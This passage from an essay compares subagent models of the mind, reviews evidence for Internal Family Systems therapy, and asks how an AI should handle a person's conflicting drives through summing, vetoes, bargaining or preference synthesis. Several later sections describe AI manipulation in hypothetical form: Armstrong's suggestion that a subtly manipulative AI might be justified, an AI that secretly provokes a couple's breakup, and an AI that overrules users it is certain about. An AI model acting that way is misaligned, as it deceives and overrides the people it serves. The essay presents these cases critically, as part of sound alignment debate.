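If the winning bid always counts as the judgement of the whole mind, nobody can ever act against that judgement, and calling the mind coherent rules nothing out. The claim is informative only if the strength of a bid reflects how much good the action is likely to do. Sotala thinks it roughly does, but a neuroscience review he quotes reports that rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of the outcome they are working for. A habit can therefore win through repetition even when nothing in the animal still predicts a benefit. Some akrasia is probably reasonable caution by a part of the mind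 that can't explain itself, but some is error.

### Weights and vetoes

A divided committee stays where it is under Wentworth's rule, whereas some bid always wins under Sotala's. If the weights in Sotala's system never changed, and each bid measured how well an action served one goal, the system would be maximising a weighted sum, which is a utility function, so it would have no preference gaps. Suppose the pepperoni member of Wentworth's pizza committee has a weight of 0.6 and the mushroom member 0.4. Pepperoni then scores 1.6 and mushroom 1.4, so the agent will pay to swap mushroom for pepperoni. If the weights are later reversed, it will pay to swap back.

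The weights in Sotala's model change with stress, mood and whatever the person has just seen, so his model allows the kind of waste that Wentworth's rules out. In one of his examples, the robot is afraid of the stove, so it abandons breakfast and distracts itself with pictures of attractive robots. It then becomes afraid of never getting anything done and hurries back to the stove, which frightens it again.

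A reply in the comments under *Why Subagents?* suggests how the two models might fit together. A person's subagents don't all have to agree, but on any question some may be "strong enough to block a given decision". If we ignore the subagents that are too weak to matter or don't care, the rest look like a committee that must agree unanimously. Wentworth likewise expects a human subagent to have a veto only over decisions that affect what it cares about. He thinks this describes how people respond when asked to trade off sacred values, which they consider wrong to exchange for anything ordinary.

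This seems right for cases like Eric's, where a protector blocks a change. But the veto rule is a poor approximation when an impulse pushes for something new, as with the smoker.

### Changing a part's mind

Sotala uses "integration" for any process that resolves a conflict between subagents. The method he describes in most detail comes from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. The therapist first gets the client to feel the old expectation, not just talk about it. While feeling it, the client also experiences something that contradicts it. Eric, for example, might recall what happened when he said no as a child while vividly remembering a friend who took a refusal cheerfully. Holding both memories in mind together can change the old expectation, and the protector then has nothing to protect him from. If Eric only practised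 saying no, the old expectation would remain and could take over again when he was under stress.

Several things stop this from happening without help. Subagents see only what reaches the workspace, so one may hold evidence that another needs but never sees. Protectors also block thoughts. Imagining a refusal can set off the same fear as refusing, so a manager learns to keep the subject out of mind, and the expectation goes untested. Giving up a belief can also be socially risky. The *Sequence introduction* mentions people whose identity depends on being good at something, and communities where certain opinions are not safe to hold.

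Some conflicts can't be resolved by showing that one side is wrong. Eric's fear is a prediction, which is false if his friends don't mind being refused, but someone who wants both a demanding career and a quiet life may have made no false prediction. Sotala recommends IFS partly because it can also help reconcile parts that are both right and have to negotiate.

This matters for the argument about completion because when Eric learns that refusing is safe, he corrects a false prediction rather than filling a preference gap. All his parts wanted him to be safe and to have time for himself, but they disagreed about what would happen if he said no. Contracts like those Wentworth and Lorell describe are needed only for the conflicts that remain after false predictions are corrected, and nobody knows what share of people's conflicts that is.

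### Can parts make binding deals?

Those contracts also have to be binding, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a reason to think that parts of a mind can't bind one another. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* that Sotala quotes, Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and keeping himself awake by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. As he puts it, his agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep.

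Minsky argues that Work needed a trick because direct control would be fatal. If Work could switch off Sleep, we would wear out our bodies, and a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, leaving each part to influence the others by roundabout means such as fantasy. If he is right, no part can force another to keep an agreement, and none can permanently give up its own veto. He observes that when we promise ourselves a reward for working, "we don't always keep our bargains".

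IFS therapists do negotiate with parts. In *What Is Going On In IFS?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of a client who discovers that one of her parts, a snake called Sabby, has been sabotaging her relationships to protect her from heartbreak. The client is supposed to find out whether Sabby accepts a proposed bargain, rather than decide the answer herself. That would make it a real negotiation, but Sabby could still break the deal.

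George Ainslie, another psychiatrist, has a theory of how such deals might hold without anyone to enforce them. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people value rewards roughly in inverse proportion to the wait. Suppose staying up late is worth 6 tonight, an early night is worth 10 tomorrow, and a person divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A week beforehand, the early night is worth more, at 1.11 to 0.75. On the evening itself, staying up is worth more, at 6 to 5.

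Now suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight, she will also do on the next six nights. Over all seven nights, the total value is higher for the early nights, at about 17.2 to 15.6. In Ainslie's account, a personal rule is a bargain of this kind between her present and future selves. She keeps it because breaking it tonight would remove her reason to expect that she will keep it tomorrow. The bargain fails as soon as she finds an exception, such as a birthday, that she doesn't think will weaken that expectation.

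Ainslie's bargainers are the same person at different times, whereas Sotala's subagents compete at the same moment. Ainslie's reasoning could still apply to subagents that meet repeatedly and can tell when a deal has been broken. But it would support small, recurring bargains better than a one-off deal like the pizza contract, so it would be surprising if human subagents bargained all the way to a single ranking.

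### Are the parts agents at all?

PJ Eby, who works with clients on changing unwanted behaviour, objected in comments on Sotala's essays that agency is an unnecessary hypothesis. A good explanation breaks something complicated into simpler pieces, but splitting a person into smaller agents leaves agency unexplained. Eby prefers to explain behaviour with rules and triggers. Some experiences are so painful that anything that keeps them out of mind gets reinforced, whether denial, distraction or a plan to become too perfect to reject. Reinforcement doesn't have to be consistent overall. Deciding to have a drink brings immediate relief and the harm comes later, so a person can keep doing what he punishes himself for.

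Eby also argues that describing parts of the mind as agents leads to false predictions, because it suggests that the parts are more flexible and strategic than they are. For example, he says people can often disrupt their inner critic by imagining it saying the same words in a squeaky or seductive voice, which would make no sense if an agent were trying to criticise them.

Sotala replied that the distinction between an agent and a set of rules is not deep. A thermostat follows a rule, but we can also describe it as trying to keep a room at a certain temperature. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so we can use whichever is more convenient. He finds the language of agents most useful when parts interact. Suppose one of the robot's subagents wants to cook, another wants to poke the hot stove, and a third wants only to prevent the poking. The third will learn to vote for cooking, because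 that keeps the robot's finger off the stove more reliably than voting for daydreaming. We would naturally call this an alliance, although reinforcement explains it completely. Sotala also conceded that many of his examples could equally well describe a single agent with conflicting beliefs.

Eby's argument is stronger in Eric's case, because the first protector behaves like a rule. An agent that wanted to keep Eric safe would try something else when constant agreement began to ruin his life. The first protector keeps making him say yes, and the new strategies come from whatever process creates new protectors. Sotala's definition of an agent is broad enough to include rules, so this doesn't refute his model. But "subagent" then means much less than it does in Wentworth's theory, where every member has a consistent ranking of all the options.

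Introspection can't easily settle whether the mind works like a committee. Eby warns that people can make almost any model of their own minds come true by thinking and acting as if it were. For example, a client who has learned to look for a part will probably find one.

### What therapy can show

In 2019, Sotala warned that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS beyond a few pilot studies. One of the larger early trials, by Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013), randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to a nine-month programme based on IFS or to a control group that was taught about the disease. Pain and physical function improved more in the IFS group. A year later that group still had fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion, but no lasting advantage in anxiety or disease activity. The control group got much less attention from therapists,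 which could account for some of the difference.

More recent studies have focused on trauma. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) gave ten adults with both post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and a substance use disorder 12 weekly group sessions and six individual ones. The study tested whether the programme was feasible and acceptable to patients, and had no comparison group. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (November 2026) examined how the therapy might work in 30 PTSD patients in a related 16-week programme. It focused on compassion, self-judgement and shame, which people can have whether or not their minds have parts. Alexander remarks in *Book Review* that there is always some new therapy doing well in its first few small studies.

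The proposed mechanism behind integration is memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it changeable for a few hours before the brain stores it again. Researchers first demonstrated it in rats. In *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy*, Lane, Ryan and colleagues propose that it explains why several quite different therapies work, including behavioural and psychodynamic ones.

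The evidence in humans is mixed. Daniela Schiller and colleagues (2010) taught 65 people to expect a mild electric shock when they saw a coloured square. The next day they showed everyone the square repeatedly without a shock, which normally reduces fear only for a while. Some people had seen a reminder ten minutes earlier, others six hours earlier, and others not at all. A day later, the fear had returned in everyone except the ten-minute group, which suggested that the new experience had altered the original memory. But when Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in a preregistered study, the reminder made no lasting difference. Even a reliable effect on a day-old fear of squares would be little evidence that memories from Eric's childhood can be altered in the same way.

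Even if large trials showed that IFS works, that would be little evidence that minds have parts. Talking to a frightened part may help because it lets people recall something painful from a distance, or because it is easier to be kind to a part, such as the snake called Sabby, than to oneself. If Lane and colleagues are right, the same change happens in therapies that never mention parts. A failed trial would also be little evidence about the basal ganglia. A better test would compare IFS with a treatment that used the same memories, contradictory experiences and amount of compassion, but talked about the client's own expectations instead of parts. If the two worked equally well, the results would be no reason to prefer Sotala's description to Eby's.

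## Should an AI unify a person's conflicting drives or treat them as separate parties?

Neither Wentworth nor Sotala has worked out a policy for AI. At the end of *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an AI that scans all the connections in someone's brain and calculates the person's preferences directly. It might find one optimiser with one utility function, or several that negotiate with one another. He expects neither picture to be complete but would bet that the second is much closer. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that human values should output a set of numbers, one for each subagent, instead of a single number. He predicts what the AI would find but doesn't say what it should do when the subagents' numbers favour different options.

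One of Sotala's readers suggested that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, would have to "respect this internal incoherence". Sotala replied that he was still working out the implications, but suggested that for a single person, ethics serves to find principles that all the subagents can broadly accept. Fear or sexual arousal temporarily gives some subagents more influence, and the principles stop them from doing things that the others would undo once the mood passed. This view counts against an AI that obeys whichever subagent is strongest at the moment, but is compatible with almost any other design.

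### One decision, three procedures

Suppose a woman can stay in her current job or take one of three others. One of her subagents cares about her career and another about her family.

| Option | Career | Family | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move abroad | 8 | −2 | 6 | excluded |
| Remote job | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Local post | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

An AI that adds up the scores will tell her to move abroad. An AI that gives each subagent a veto will rule that out, because the family subagent would be worse off. Both subagents prefer either of the other jobs to staying, but they disagree about which is better, so there is a preference gap and the AI has to ask her. A third AI might use Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that considers only the options that leave every party better off than if the talks failed, which here means staying. Of those options,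 it picks the one with the largest product of gains, which is the remote job.

The sum weights a point of career and a point of family equally. If a point of family is worth twice as much, the local post wins with 9, against 7 for the remote job and 4 for moving abroad. The remote job doesn't win at any exchange rate, because whenever family counts for enough that it beats moving abroad, the local post scores higher still.

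The veto assumes much less, since it uses only the order in which each subagent ranks the options. Nash bargaining also uses the relative sizes of each subagent's own gains, but it needs no exchange rate between subagents, because doubling all the family scores would double every product without changing which is largest. Its result does depend on the starting point. If staying were worth 1.5 to the family subagent, the remote job would be an improvement of only 0.5 and the local post 2.5, so bargaining would pick the local post.

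A lottery could leave both subagents better off than the remote job would. A 30% chance of moving abroad and a 70% chance of the local post is worth (3.1, 2.2), compared with (3, 2) for the remote job. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are meant to capture this sort of gain, and the agreement would again have to be binding.

### The case for one ranking

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out a detailed plan for unifying a person's preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring what the person wants, but people have to supply the right assumptions and the method of synthesis. The plan starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between two situations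 that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.

The AI then has to combine these preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, summarizes how. The AI sorts them by level, with preferences about preferences above preferences about the world, then works from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. So if the woman in the example wishes she were less ruled by ambition, the AI can give her career less weight before it compares the jobs. This partly answers the objection that the exchange rate used to add preferences together is arbitrary, because the rate would come partly from her.

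The synthesis is also supposed to remove mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI records that he wants happiness and respect. If he is wrong about this, the AI steers him away from the relationship. This resembles what Sotala calls integration, except that the AI corrects the false prediction only in its model of him, and he may go on believing it.

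Armstrong mainly argues that nobody can avoid the problem for long. Powerful AI will put people in situations that no human has had to judge, and an AI that determines most of what happens next will have resolved their conflicts somehow, even if nobody told it how. He thinks a rough synthesis would be enough to prevent disasters. An AI might notice that human contact sometimes causes pain and consider abolishing it, but almost everyone's partial preferences would count heavily against that. This is a good reason to consult many preferences but less clearly a reason to merge them, since a veto would also save human contact.

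One critic objected that he values conscious experience but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any, so an AI couldn't extend his preference to every possible world just by applying standard machine learning. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. His later work, discussed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), concerns how an AI should extend its concepts to situations unlike those in which it learned them.

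People also might not accept the result. Armstrong expected many to rebel if a machine told them what their true preferences were, and suggested that a subtly manipulative AI might be justified if its synthesis was safe. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less, which seems right. Also, if the woman would reject the ranking unless the AI manipulated her, she has not endorsed it through her own preferences about preferences.

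### What behaviour leaves out

Armstrong looks inside people's heads because an earlier result showed that behaviour alone does not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all its biases. For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that would turn one into the other. The smoker may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants, want not to smoke and be systematically bad at acting on that, or want nothing and simply follow rules. Even an AI that could predict everything he would ever do could not tell which of these is true.

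An AI can't reliably work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of his behavior. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the explanation that a man competently pursues cigarettes is about as simple as the explanation that he perfectly defeats his own wish to avoid them. The explanation most people would find reasonable, that he is partly rational and has some particular weaknesses, is more complicated than either. The argument is partly informal, because simplicity depends on the language of the description, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that any reasonable language gives this result. They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone.

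Forcing people to choose creates a different problem. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an AI that learns from a person's choices and can then act, do nothing or defer to the person. They suppose that when someone with two utility functions is forced to compare options she can't rank, she combines the functions using a weight that varies randomly around its usual value.

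The woman in the example would then take the remote job whenever her career's share of the weight was above one half, and the local post whenever it was below. If that share averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05, she will choose the remote job about 84% of the time. An AI that assumes she has one utility function would conclude that she prefers the remote job and makes a mistake 16% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such an AI is also certain about her utilities, it will never defer to her, because it would expect her only to add errors.

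If she can instead say that she can't rank the two jobs, and makes no other mistakes, then deferring to her is never worse than acting or doing nothing. But when she does make mistakes, an AI that is certain about what she wants will still overrule her. The AI therefore has to be uncertain about what people want, as well as letting them leave options unranked. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually collect preferences by making people choose between two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

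*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains why better records of choices may not help. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have been torn at first and then made up her mind, and the record would be the same in all three cases. Asking people to label the gaps in their preferences would help only if they could tell a gap from a tie or from uncertainty, and Wang doubts that such labeling would work on a large scale.

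Wang's proposed solution resembles Thornley's example of the person who weighs love and money imprecisely. The AI contains several reward models with slightly different weights, and it prefers one option to another only when all the models rank them the same way. In the job example, suppose the models give career between 40% and 60% of the weight. They all rank moving abroad above staying, because a gain of 8 for career outweighs a loss of 2 for family at any weight in that range. A family subagent with a veto would block the move. The models differ on whether moving abroad is better than the local post, so the AI would report a hard choice between those two. Wang's solution seems to describe someone who is torn but would give up a little family life for a great career better than the veto does. But somebody still has to decide which weights are permissible.

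Wang argues that AI agents that optimise a weighted sum can't recognise hard choices. The argument fits language models less well, since they can say that a choice is hard. Wang replies that they are only playing the part of a decision-maker. That may be true, but an assistant would still be useful if it reliably noticed when its user was torn and asked about it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the basic thing an AI should serve. It proposes aligning AI with the norms of the role it plays. Wang replies that those norms can also conflict in ways that leave options unranked.

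### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies already merge their users' conflicting drives, based mostly on what people do. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts. It weights the probability that the user will like a post by 1, comment on it by 3 and share it by 10. It then adds points for the time the user will probably spend on the post and subtracts some for clickbait and low-quality news. Each post ends up with a single score, so the feed has no preference gaps.

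Brown argues that such feeds frustrate people's second-order desires, their desires about which desires to act on. Someone may click on every argument she sees and wish that she didn't, but her clicks don't record that wish. Brown would prefer feeds that users can control and that explain their recommendations. Her case is philosophical and doesn't show how often what people click differs from what they say they want.

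*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models what a user would have to do to correct the feed. Her reflective side decides whether to start listening to a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues. Suppose she wants calm music while she works. Calm recommendations keep her listening for 4 songs on average, and distracting ones for 10. If she always accepts both, an algorithm that maximises listening will recommend distracting music, so her impulsive side gets its way without her having to refuse anything. To change that, she has to refuse more than 60% of the distracting recommendations, so that each yields fewer than 4 songs on average.

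People's clicks also depend on what they have been shown. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommendation algorithm learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging, even after the campaign ended. The experiment measured engagement, not whether users got more of what they would say they wanted. But it suggests that clicks aren't a fixed record of someone's preferences, because the feed helps to produce those clicks.

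### Who gets a seat?

If merging drives loses so much, the AI could treat each subagent as a party with its own claim, but it would then have to know how many parties there are. Suppose the woman's concern for her family comes from two subagents, one attached to her partner and the other to her parents, each with the family scores in the table. The veto gives the same answer as before. The sum now favors the local post, with 9 against 7 for the remote job and 4 for moving abroad. Bargaining also switches to the local post, whose product of gains is now 16, against 12 for the remote job. The AI can't tell from the woman's refusals alone which count is right.

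The veto avoids this problem but favours whatever the person already has. If the woman already lives abroad, her career subagent will veto any move home. If she has taken the remote job, her family subagent can't move her to the local post. An AI that respected these vetoes would give opposite advice to two people with identical drives because one of them had received an offer first.

Some subagents also seem to deserve less say than others. Suppose the woman has a protector, like Eric's, that learned in childhood that leaving a familiar place ends badly. If it had a veto, it would block all three jobs. Excluding it seems reasonable if its prediction is false, but the AI would first have to decide that the fear is a prediction and not something she values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI can't make this kind of judgement from behaviour alone.

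moridinamael (2021), in *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, suggests asking how every other subagent would feel if a given one got what it wanted, and perhaps ignoring those with very low scores. The aim is to exclude the part of a person that resembles Sauron, the tyrant in *The Lord of the Rings*. A craving for cigarettes might fail this test. So might sexual desire or competitiveness, and moridinamael worries about an AI that tidied those away. The test also adds up reactions across subagents, so it needs the count and the exchange rate that a veto was supposed to make unnecessary.

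### Helping the person decide

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that an AI can go badly wrong whether it serves the whole person or the parts. In their first example, someone asks for help being more productive at work, and the AI makes her care less about her friends, family, sports and art. It does what she asked at the expense of most of her subagents. In the second, someone asks for a holiday destination for himself and his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue, concludes that he really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

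They are also sceptical of giving the parts more computing power and letting them bargain. Some values are harder to work out than others, so the parts with simple values might gain while the others lose out. They also expect many combinations of preferences and meta-preferences (preferences about preferences) to be stable, so consulting people's meta-preferences doesn't settle the matter either.

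Moridinamael proposes having the AI nudge people towards resolving their inner conflicts themselves. Some beliefs disappear once a person sees them clearly, as can happen in therapy or meditation, and the AI could guide people towards seeing them that way. It would choose beliefs that the person would be glad to lose, both before and after losing them. Moridinamael doesn't want it to remove every part of a person that true information would dissolve, because proof that human life has no cosmic meaning might destroy something people need.

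This is more attractive than having the AI calculate and impose an answer, because the person's own subagents change their minds. But in moridinamael's version, the AI knows things that the woman doesn't and isn't supposed to simply tell her, which makes it hard to distinguish help from manipulation. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence that the AI helped, because the AI may have caused the approval too. It would be safer for the AI to tell her that a fear seems to be blocking all three jobs, show her the evidence against that fear, and let her reject the suggestion.

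Even if she loses the fear, she may still be torn between the remote job and the local post. Wang thinks people can settle such a choice by deliberating until they have a preference, and that they partly remake themselves in doing so. No known AI can do this in the same way, and Wang doubts we should want one to do it for us. An AI could reasonably toss a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, but it should normally ask her about the two jobs. A self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger, so somebody has to decide in advance how the car will make those choices.
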